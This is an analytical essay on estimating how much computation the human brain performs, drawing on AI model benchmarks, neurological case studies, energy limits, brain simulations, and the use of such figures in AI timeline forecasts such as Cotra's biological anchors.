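An animal that is hungry, thirsty and frightened has to decide which of these to act on. In one experiment, researchers let thirsty mice drink until they stopped, then activated neurons that sense thirst. The mice drank again, and activity across the brain returned to the pattern it had shown when they were thirsty. A small group of cells can therefore change what most of the brain is doing.

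Such signals probably add little arithmetic, because a few slowly changing numbers can describe a need and every other part of a program can read them. The computation needed to use them is hard to estimate, because emotions affect what people notice and remember and how much risk they take, and no benchmark compares a machine with a person on all of this at once.

The brain also controls breathing, temperature, hormones and blood pressure. Whether an estimate should include the computation for these functions depends on what the estimate is for. An emulation of a whole person needs some substitute for these functions, but a program that writes software doesn't, because it has no body to regulate. Carlsmith asks about cognitive tasks, so most of this computation falls outside his estimate.

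### Speech, language and other people

Speech recognition now takes little computation. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B, from 2025, has 600 million parameters and turns each second of sound into 12.5 pieces, so it takes 2 × 6e8 × 12.5 = 1.5e10 FLOP/s. Drexler's estimate used 1e9 FLOP/s for an older system. Neither figure covers everything people do when they listen. The CoAtNet estimate is based on vision rather than speech, partly because programs could not follow one voice among many at a party as people do.

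For producing language, a suitable model is Trinity-Large-Thinking, whose parameters anyone can download. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* gives it about 400 billion parameters. They are divided among many small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of these for each token, so about 13 billion parameters are active at a time:

2 × 13e9 parameters = 2.6e10 FLOP per token

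People speak at around three or four tokens a second. At five tokens a second, Trinity takes 1.3e11 FLOP/s.

Understanding other people means working out what they know, want and intend to do. A language model does some of this whenever it answers a question, and there is no obvious way to separate the computation this takes from the computation used for language. Much of human social understanding also depends on faces, tone of voice and timing, which a text model never receives.

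### One budget, counted twice

The simplest way to combine these functions is to run a separate system for each and add up the computation. The total for five of them is 2.1e13 FLOP/s. But three of the five systems start by extracting features from images, so the total includes much the same work three times.

Suppose V-JEPA 2 supplied image features to VGGT and π0. VGGT's own image network has about 300 million of its 1.2 billion parameters, and dropping it would save a quarter of VGGT's computation. π0 could also drop its image network, but it would save much more computation if its main network received a 50-piece summary of the scene instead of 768 raw patches.

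| Function | System | Separate systems (FLOP/s) | Shared vision (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scene from glimpses | VGGT | 1.0e13 | 7.5e12 |
| Motion and hidden objects | V-JEPA 2 | 2.6e12 | 2.6e12 |
| Controlling two arms | π0 | 8.4e12 | 1.4e12 |
| Recognising speech | Parakeet | 1.5e10 | 1.5e10 |
| Producing language | Trinity | 1.3e11 | 1.3e11 |
| Total | | 2.1e13 | 1.2e13 |

Sharing cuts the total by nearly half. But nobody has built this combination, and features that are good for one purpose may leave out something another needs. A 2018 study that Carlsmith cites provides some evidence that the general arrangement works. Its best network for recognising both speech and music had common early stages, then split into two pathways.

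Double counting therefore changes this budget by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. For image classification, Carlsmith used a middle value of 100 for how many times as much computation a system would need to match people fully. If that factor applied to every system, the shared budget would be 1.2e15 FLOP/s. Double counting is more serious when someone scales each system up to a whole brain and adds the results, because each scaled estimate already covers all of the brain's functions.

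The language entry is oddly small. In this budget, seeing a room and moving two arms through it takes around 100 times as much computation as writing about it. Part of the reason is that a few images contain thousands of patches, while a sentence contains perhaps 20 tokens. The vision systems may also do a lot of computation that nobody has yet learned to avoid.

### What general-purpose models change

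Shor and Shah were discussing models that could do only one thing. Current general-purpose models read, write, program, interpret pictures and operate computers with a single set of parameters, and some can also control robots. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot. That was higher than most systems built to control robots, and the previous version scored 27.6%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying the model improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

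With such a model, the share of the brain that each task uses matters less. An estimator can list the tasks the model does as well as people and conclude that its computation is enough for all of them, without deciding which neurons they occupy. Anthropic does not publish Fable's size, but Trinity's is public. At five tokens a second, Trinity uses about 1/7,700 of 1e15 FLOP/s. At 100 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, it uses about 1/380. It would have to process about 38,000 tokens a second to use all 1e15 FLOP/s.

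A larger model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if the model used all of them for every token, generating five tokens a second would take 2.8e13 FLOP/s, or 1/36 of the budget. In 2020, Storrs compared GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, which are 570 to 5,700 times as numerous. The brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters.

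Models often write out long reasoning before they answer, so a person's speaking rate may understate how many tokens a model needs. A better comparison is the total computation over a long job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which draws on data from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain does the equivalent of 4.3e19 FLOP in 12 hours. With that much computation, a model that uses as many FLOP per token as Trinity could produce 1.7 billion tokens. A model that uses 100 times as many FLOP per token could still produce 17 million, the length of more than a hundred novels.

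For work with text and code, then, 1e15 FLOP/s looks generous. Trinity is weaker than the best closed models. It scored 76.3 on a test of difficult science questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.2. But Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months, so we should soon be able to use open models with published sizes to do the same calculation for abilities that only closed models have today.

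A model that succeeds at METR's tasks half the time has not matched a person who nearly always succeeds. The tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check. Models may do worse on less tidy work, such as open-ended research, because no program can check whether a first attempt is good enough.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe. His definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and other people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wanted, which is a failure of social understanding.

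We can't tell from these gaps how much more computation a model would need. Better training might remove them without increasing the computation per token, as it has removed many earlier ones. The largest gap in the inventory is learning. A year in a job changes a person's brain, but a model in use normally keeps its parameters fixed and retains new information only as text that it can reread.

### People with parts of the brain missing

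The brain may also contain parts that a program could do without. The cerebellum, which has 80% of the brain's neurons, is the obvious candidate. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked without help until she was seven, and she had never run or jumped. As an adult she had an unsteady walk, slightly slurred speech and mild intellectual impairment. She was married and had a daughter.

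In Carlsmith's high case, leaving out the cerebellum would reduce the estimate by only about a quarter, from 3e17 to about 2.2e17 FLOP/s. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each. They send their outputs to about 15 million large Purkinje cells. If each Purkinje cell has 100,000 to 200,000 synapses, the total is 1.5e12 to 3e12, at most 3% of the brain's synapses. Leaving out the cerebellum would therefore hardly change the computation for transmission and learning, though it would reduce the computation for determining when neurons fire from 1e17 to 2e16 FLOP/s.

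The woman's brain had also grown up without a cerebellum, which gave other regions years to take over some of its work. If they did, her brain may still have been doing that computation elsewhere. She has never been able to run, so her case is poor evidence that the cerebellum can be left out of an estimate of the computation needed for everything a healthy brain can do.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. The children lose half their field of view and fine control of one hand, but most can walk, and many talk and go to school. Kliemann and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, scanned six adults who had had the operation as children. The remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks for functions such as vision, movement and attention. Connections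 within each network were about as strong as in other people, and connections between networks were stronger.

In most people, the left hemisphere contributes more to reading words and the right contributes more to recognising faces. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested both in people who had lost one hemisphere in childhood. These participants averaged over 80% on both, whichever hemisphere remained, though people with two hemispheres did better. An estimator who assigned face recognition to the right hemisphere would therefore have the wrong task share for someone with only the left.

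If half the cortex could do everything the whole cortex does, the estimate would fall by about a factor of two, which is much less than the factor of 10,000 between the ends of Carlsmith's range. The patients' lower scores suggest that the actual reduction would be even smaller.

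## Checking the figure against energy, wiring and simulations

Researchers can check an estimate of the brain's computation without a benchmark by comparing the estimate with the brain's energy supply, the traffic along its connections, the information in a person's behaviour, or the computation that brain simulations use.

### The energy it takes to erase a bit

Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, but you can't tell from 81 alone which two numbers were added, so a computer that keeps only the answer has erased information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing information always releases heat. Erasure leaves the computer with fewer possible states, which lowers its entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the computer and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the computer loses, and this takes energy.

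The minimum energy for each bit is k × T × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Carlsmith applied this to a brain that runs on 20 watts at 310 K:

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3e-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3e-21 joules = 7e21 erasures per second

The true number is probably lower. Most estimates of the brain's power use are between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40% of it goes to upkeep, such as making proteins.

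An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and returns one of the same length. With 8-bit numbers, it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer saves one of the inputs. A computer with the brain's power and temperature could therefore perform at most about 1e21 such operations per second. Existing circuits also erase their intermediate results. In one comparison of multiplier designs, even the most efficient erased 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 1e19 per second.

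### Why the energy limit is not a strict ceiling

These limits apply to a computer that performs ordinary FLOPs, and the brain may work differently. Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but a program might need many FLOPs to reproduce a process that erases very few. For example, a computer may need a huge number of FLOPs to find the two prime factors of a number, but finding them doesn't have to erase any bits, because multiplying the factors gives the number back.

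In theory, any computation can use reversible steps, which keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. For example, a reversible multiplication could save one of the two numbers it multiplies along with the product. The extra memory and time are fairly modest, so a brain that worked this way could do much more with 20 watts than the calculation suggests.

Simulating a physical system can also take far more FLOPs than the system could perform with its own energy. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's individual molecules would take 1e43 FLOP/s, about 1e21 times the limit of 7e21, although the brain itself uses only 20 watts.

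Many of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless expected the brain's tasks to need far fewer FLOP/s than the limit allows. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected computing systems to erase about one bit per operation. Another physicist, Jess Riedel, pointed out that the brain has to discard most of what the senses take in. For example, trillions of photons may hit the eye before a person decides whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right.

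Carlsmith was more persuaded by how much energy the brain's parts use. A spike in the cortex releases more than 1e10 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, whereas reversible hardware would have to release almost none. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. But Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thinks some processes in the brain could be close to reversible, and Christiano noted that evolution might have used reversible operations from the start.

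Christiano still expected a much lower limit. He was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second, so its computation would be equivalent to less than 2e19 FLOP/s.

Dividing the brain's power by each estimate shows how efficient the brain would have to be:

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Energy per FLOP, as a multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
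|---|---|
| 1e13 | 700 million |
| 1e15 | 7 million |
| 1e17 | 70,000 |
| 2e21 (seven-layer network for each neuron) | 3.5 |

A V100 uses about a billion times the minimum energy. The brain would be about 150 times more efficient than the chip if it did 1e15 FLOP/s, and about 300 million times more efficient if it did 2e21. The energy check therefore counts against the idea that neurons do as much computation as the networks Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate them.

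A 1998 estimate allows a rough check of the lower figures. It put the energy that synapses and cells use at between 1e5 and 1e8 times kT for each bit they "observe". If observing one bit were worth one FLOP, 20 watts would be enough for 5e13 to 5e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's mechanistic range. But he was unsure what "observing" a bit meant in this estimate, so it supports the lower figures only weakly.

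Carlsmith concluded that the requirement is very unlikely to exceed 7e21 FLOP/s, and he thought 1e21, or even 1e20, was probably more than enough. His reasons depend mostly on how wasteful biological parts seem to be, and only indirectly on Landauer's principle.

### Signals along the brain's connections

The communication method starts with how fast the brain moves information. One measure of this for computers is traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the test, a computer searches a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows each second.

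AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates that a human brain performs 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), treating neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike through a synapse as one traversed edge. AI Impacts also compared the TEPS and FLOP/s of eight top supercomputers and found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Multiplying the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

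The multiplication assumes that the brain has the same ratio of computation to information movement as a supercomputer. But brains evolved under different constraints from those engineers work under, and the best ratio depends on the task. The ratio has also changed in computers, as older processors did less arithmetic for each unit of data they moved.

The result is also not independent of the mechanistic method, because the TEPS figure counts spikes through synapses. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike through a synapse, and using the supercomputers' ratio of FLOPS to TEPS amounts to allowing 500 to 600. The higher figure comes from how engineers build supercomputers and isn't evidence about what happens at a synapse.

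Christiano suggested more generally that if two machines are about equally good at something we can measure, our best guess is that they are about equally good at something we can't. He roughly estimated that the brain moves 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3e11 to and from other chips. Since the chip moves 10 to 300 times as much information per second, the brain's computation might be no more than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s.

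Comparing memory instead of communication raises the estimate at least 3,000-fold. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not examined these figures closely and gave them little weight, though he thought the approach deserved more work.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, the retina researcher whom Carlsmith had consulted, reviewed a century of experiments on reaction times, typing and similar tasks. According to ZME Science, they concluded that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in far more.

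A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Someone who types 120 words a minute produces about 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character conveys only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second.

This calculation includes only the text, not the movements that produced it. The typist is also sitting upright, moving their eyes and correcting the path of each finger. A person crossing rocky ground may make few conscious decisions but has to adjust many muscles continuously. The brain has to compute these adjustments even if the calculation leaves them out, and counting them as output would give a higher rate.

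Even if 10 bits per second were right for everything people do, it wouldn't limit the computation needed to choose those bits. Suppose someone has to find the smaller prime factor of a 20-digit number. The answer has at most ten digits, or about 33 bits, which a person could report in about three seconds at 10 bits per second. A program that tried every possible divisor might need 1e10 divisions, or about 3e9 per second to finish in the same three seconds. Better methods need far fewer steps, but with known methods the work still grows much faster than the length of the answer.

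Language models also show that output is only loosely related to computation. If Kimi K3 used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 200 times as much computation as Trinity to produce text at the same speed. A brain that conveys 10 bits per second could therefore need 1e13 or 1e17 FLOP/s.

### How large and how fast simulations are

Researchers can measure the computation a brain simulation uses, which may make it a more direct check. But the measurement shows that this much computation is enough for an animal's abilities only if the simulated brain has those abilities.

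| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Speed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | More than 125,000 | 5e7 | Single point | One graphics processor can run a model of this size | Responses involved in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 2.6e10 | Branching, with many compartments | 32 seconds per simulated second | None |
| Human-scale network, 2026 | 86 billion | 1e14 | Single point | Not reported | None |

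Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions ran the mouse simulation on the supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), where some of them work, describes a model that includes the branches of neurons and the activation of individual synapses. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than real time, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

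In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the human-scale simulation on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A 2024 human-scale simulation had the same number of neurons but about half as many synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors.

LineShine performed 2.44e16 FLOP/s during the run, and the main stage of the simulation took about 2,900 seconds. The computing power needed to run the network in real time also depends on how much brain activity that stage covered, which Feng and colleagues don't report. Running in real time would take about 7e19 FLOP/s if the stage covered one second of activity, or about 7e17 FLOP/s if it covered 100 seconds.

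For the mouse, both numbers are available. Feng and colleagues put the Fugaku run at an estimated 7.31e15 FLOP/s. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second:

7.31e15 FLOP/s × 32 = 2.3e17 FLOP per simulated second

2.3e17 ÷ 9e6 neurons = 2.6e10 FLOP/s per neuron in real time

This is slightly more than the 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron for the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. The simulation's rate would give 2.6e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 human neurons, more than the brain's energy could support if the brain performed ordinary 8-bit operations. The simulation needs so much computation because it calculates the voltage in many parts of every neuron, but it doesn't show that a mouse's abilities depend on all of those voltages.

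Older runs show that a faster computer doesn't always bring a simulation closer to real time, because researchers also use it to simulate larger or more detailed networks. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a run of 16 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each that took 33.6 seconds per simulated second, almost the same as the much more detailed mouse simulation. A network of 1.86 billion neurons took 2,482 seconds per simulated second on Japan's K computer.

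### What slows them down

These simulations used little of the supercomputers' arithmetic capacity. The mouse simulation used about 2% of Fugaku's capacity, although it ran on most of its nodes. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.2e18 FLOP/s, and the human-scale network used about 1% of that.

One reason is that spikes produce many tiny messages. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, while network links typically need packets of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. Their program groups messages that are going the same way. It also uses the natural delay between a spike and its arrival to send some messages while the processors do other work.

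Memory is another constraint. Because the network's connections are random and never change, the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a stored seed whenever the neuron fires, as Izhikevich's program did. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22% of the original. A network that learned would have to store every synapse that had changed, so the saving would shrink as it learned more.

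Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues also conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the links between processors limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. They estimate 3e5 to 4e6 FLOP/s for each mouse neuron, using models with one to five compartments. By their estimate, simulating a whole mouse brain takes about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single graphics processor can do that much arithmetic but has only about 0.3 terabytes of memory.

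The report's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives 5e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for a mouse brain and 1e19 for a human brain. Its mouse range is 50 to 100 times higher than the earlier mouse figure, and only the earlier figure follows from the estimates per neuron. Multiplying those estimates by 86 billion human neurons gives 2.6e16 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s, which is near the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and about 30 to 400 times below the summary's human figure.

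### Whether a simulated brain behaves like the animal

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal processes that cause them, at a chosen level of detail. They describe human-scale runs as feasibility tests, and find meaningful progress towards emulating whole brains only in small animals.

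The human-scale network on LineShine was designed to reproduce a brain at rest. It had no body and could not learn, and random signals stood in for background activity. Feng and colleagues based its long-distance connections on brain scans, which show how strongly small blocks of tissue connect but not which individual neurons do. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from an area involved in touch and found steadier firing in the normal version than in one meant to represent epilepsy. The network performed no task, so the run does not put an upper bound on the computation needed for human abilities.

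The mouse simulation covers only the cortex, so it also can't show how much computation a mouse's behaviour requires. The Allen Institute presents it as a way to test ideas about how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention. Futurism reports that researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network with as many neurons as the human cortex, but this was a test of scale and didn't examine whether the network had human abilities.

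The fly model has been more informative about behaviour. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from the wiring diagram of a real fly's brain (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the motor neurons for feeding fire, and the researchers confirmed this by activating those neurons with light in living flies. The model also identified a small grooming circuit that responds to touch on the antennae.

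In March 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, showed this brain model controlling a simulated body with 87 joints. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean virtual dust from its antennae, and then eats. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

Much of this behaviour comes from outside the brain model. Real flies have more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the program uses only a handful of them. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The researchers set by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The simulated visual system is active but has little effect on what the fly does.

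Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested how much we can infer about a brain from watching its body walk. Her team connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate the worm model's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and none of them evolved to control legs, so the trained network must have supplied much of what walking required.

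Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said that a random network might also make Eon's fly walk. Replacing the brain model's wiring with random connections would test this. If the fly still walked, its walking would not be evidence that the model had captured how a fly controls its legs. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is not "a full blown copy of a fly".

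The taste experiments are better evidence, because researchers made the predictions from the wiring and checked them in real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for mouse neurons imply that a fly brain of 140,000 neurons would need 4e10 to 6e11 FLOP/s, and probably less, because fly neurons have fewer synapses. This is an upper bound only for the few responses that researchers have checked, not for everything a fly does, because the model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

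## Using the figure in forecasts and in judgements about minds

Forecasters compare an estimate of the brain's compute with the growth of computing to predict when powerful AI will arrive. Writers on ethics use the estimate to compare the importance of different minds, or to work out how many minds a computer could run. Because computing power grows exponentially, a thousandfold error in the estimate may move a forecast by only a decade, but it changes a count of minds a thousandfold.

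### From a brain to a date

The most influential forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra's model has two parts: how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and when that much would become affordable.

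For the first part, Cotra took about 1e16 FLOP/s as her central estimate for running a transformative model, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. She then converted this speed into a number of parameters, and the parameters into a number of training examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of her main critics, describes the result as about 1e13 rounds of training on a network with 3e14 parameters. If each round covers one second of the model's activity:

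1e16 FLOP × 1e13 rounds = 1e29 FLOP

Adjusting the parameters makes this two or three times larger. It also grows with what Cotra called the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. Her versions with short, medium and long horizons needed roughly 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model when she was writing, had taken about 1e23.

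Cotra combined these estimates with others that used biology differently. One started from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 1e24 FLOP at 1e15 FLOP/s for 30 years. Another added up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She gave each estimate a weight and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of them were too low.

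For the second part, she projected how much companies would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What the bee comparison did to the forecast

The model assumes that AI will need roughly as much computation as a brain to do comparable work. Nobody could check this for human abilities in 2020, so Cotra cited the similarity between bees and vision models as support. Eleni Shor's efficiency ratio of 1,000 suggested that the models needed much less computation than bees.

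Shor, writing as guicost, divided Carlsmith's range for the human brain by 1,000, which gave 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a transformative model. When she entered this range in Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She advised readers to move only to 2045, because she was very unsure of the ratio.

A smaller model takes fewer FLOP per example and also needs fewer examples. If the number of examples is proportional to model size, training compute falls with the square of the reduction in model size. The middle of Shor's range is 1e12 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times below Cotra's central figure, because Shor also removed the extra factor of ten that Cotra had allowed. Training compute would then fall by a factor of 1e8.

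Cotra's projections had the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, growing about 3.6-fold per year. At that rate, a factor of 1e8 is worth 14 years, close to the 15 that Shor found. The full model mixes several estimates, some of which don't depend on the size of the brain in this way, so the following figures are only a rough guide:

| Change to the size of the model | Change to training compute | Effect on the date |
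|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times smaller (Shor's calculation) | 1e8 times less | 14 years sooner |
| 1,000 times smaller (her ratio alone) | 1e6 times less | 11 years sooner |
| 20 times smaller (Shah's guess) | 400 times less | 5 years sooner |
| 2.5 times larger (recounted ratio with Shah's discount) | 6 times more | 1 year later |

Rohin Shah thought his discounted ratio of 20 would still bring the date forward to about 2045. Applying the same discount to the ratio from the direct count of the classifier's operations gives 0.4, which hardly changes the forecast.

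Shor also thought her result gave Cotra's approach some support, because the gap between bees and classifiers was no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates for brains. A much larger gap would have made her doubt comparisons between brains and AI. This is a weak test. The uncertainty about the bee's brain alone covers a factor of more than 5,000, so bees and classifiers could differ greatly in efficiency and still pass.

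### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that the computation in a brain is the wrong thing to measure, because the computation AI needs depends on how much people know about building it. He says forecasters can plot the growth of computing power but not of the relevant knowledge, and they don't know how much computation a given level of knowledge would require.

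Yudkowsky compares forecasts based on the brain's computation with forecasts based on its energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasting from computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

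Moravec used his early brain estimate of 1e13 operations per second to predict strong AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it by then, but strong AI did not arrive.

Yudkowsky is also confident that AI could match people with less computation than a brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so anything we do in a fraction of a second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but many slow processors can't always do the work of a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. He adds that neurons use around half a million times as much energy as physics requires. This supports him less, because it concerns the energy used per operation, not the number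 of operations a mind needs.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that energy would be a reasonable basis for a forecast if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power and reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought this pattern did roughly hold for computation. The bee comparison therefore matters more to the argument than its short treatment in Cotra's report suggests, because it is one of the few ways to check the pattern.

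### Whether the anchors give a bound

Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method, but defends it as a way to bound when transformative AI will arrive (Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*). Suppose that training a brain-sized network by brute force would work. Once someone can afford to do that, they will build transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper method found in the meantime. The date when brute force becomes affordable is then a "soft" upper bound on when the AI arrives. A new approach to AI would make it arrive earlier, which is consistent with the bound.

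Yudkowsky objected that the argument assumes the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

An upper bound on the date requires an upper bound at every step. The running speed has to be enough for all the relevant tasks, the amount of training has to be enough to find the right program, and the money and hardware have to arrive no later than the model assumes. Cotra mostly used central estimates. Her 1e16 FLOP/s is below the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and far below the 1e21 FLOP/s that he was over 90% confident would be enough. Even 1e21 would not bound the amount of training needed, because Carlsmith's figures assume that someone already has the software.

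Karnofsky's argument therefore has the right form for a bound, but the numbers in the model don't provide one. Cotra knew this. She thought the model's structure made its dates too late, but that other problems, such as finding suitable training data, could make them too early, and she treated the result as a rough central estimate.

Shor's adjustment makes the model even less of a bound. It divides the brain's figure by a ratio from one task, which turns a budget that might be sufficient into a guess about the minimum. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for human tasks, 1e16 is too, but the bee experiment doesn't show that 1e12 is enough.

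The evolutionary estimate comes closer to a bound, since evolution did produce human brains. But it counts only the computation inside nervous systems, and anyone repeating the process would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Epoch AI has tried to bound training compute without using brains, by extrapolating from how language models improve with more training.

An upper bound on the date also does not rule out an early arrival. Even if 2050 were a perfect upper bound, it would not be a reason to expect the arrival to be 30 years away.

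### How the forecast has fared

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026), he credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and roughly how much spending on data centres would grow. But he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, because most forecasts have moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

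He mainly blames Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. In Epoch AI's later data, the figure was 200%. With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold per year instead of 3.6-fold. Increasing effective compute by a factor of 1e12 takes 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

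Cotra based the 30% figure mainly on a narrow-task benchmark. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's score halved every 16 months, which implies an improvement of 68% per year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. She admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

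Her reason was sensible, but the error was in the opposite direction. AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2019, which made progress look slow. Using the benchmark's own rate would have helped, but not enough, because her forecast would still have had effective compute growing only about 4.7-fold per year.

The brain figure may have contributed more to the error in Cotra's forecast than Alexander suggests. He cites John Crox's 2025 reassessment of a later model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's by allowing AI to speed up AI research. Crox updated the growth rates, which alone moved the central date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the computation required for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32, which alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. With both changes, the date was late 2028.

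Crox derived the lower requirement by estimating that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then scaling up from there. He conceded that this percentage was hard to support with data, so his reassessment doesn't prove that the original requirement was too high. But correcting the growth rate alone was not enough to produce his earlier date.

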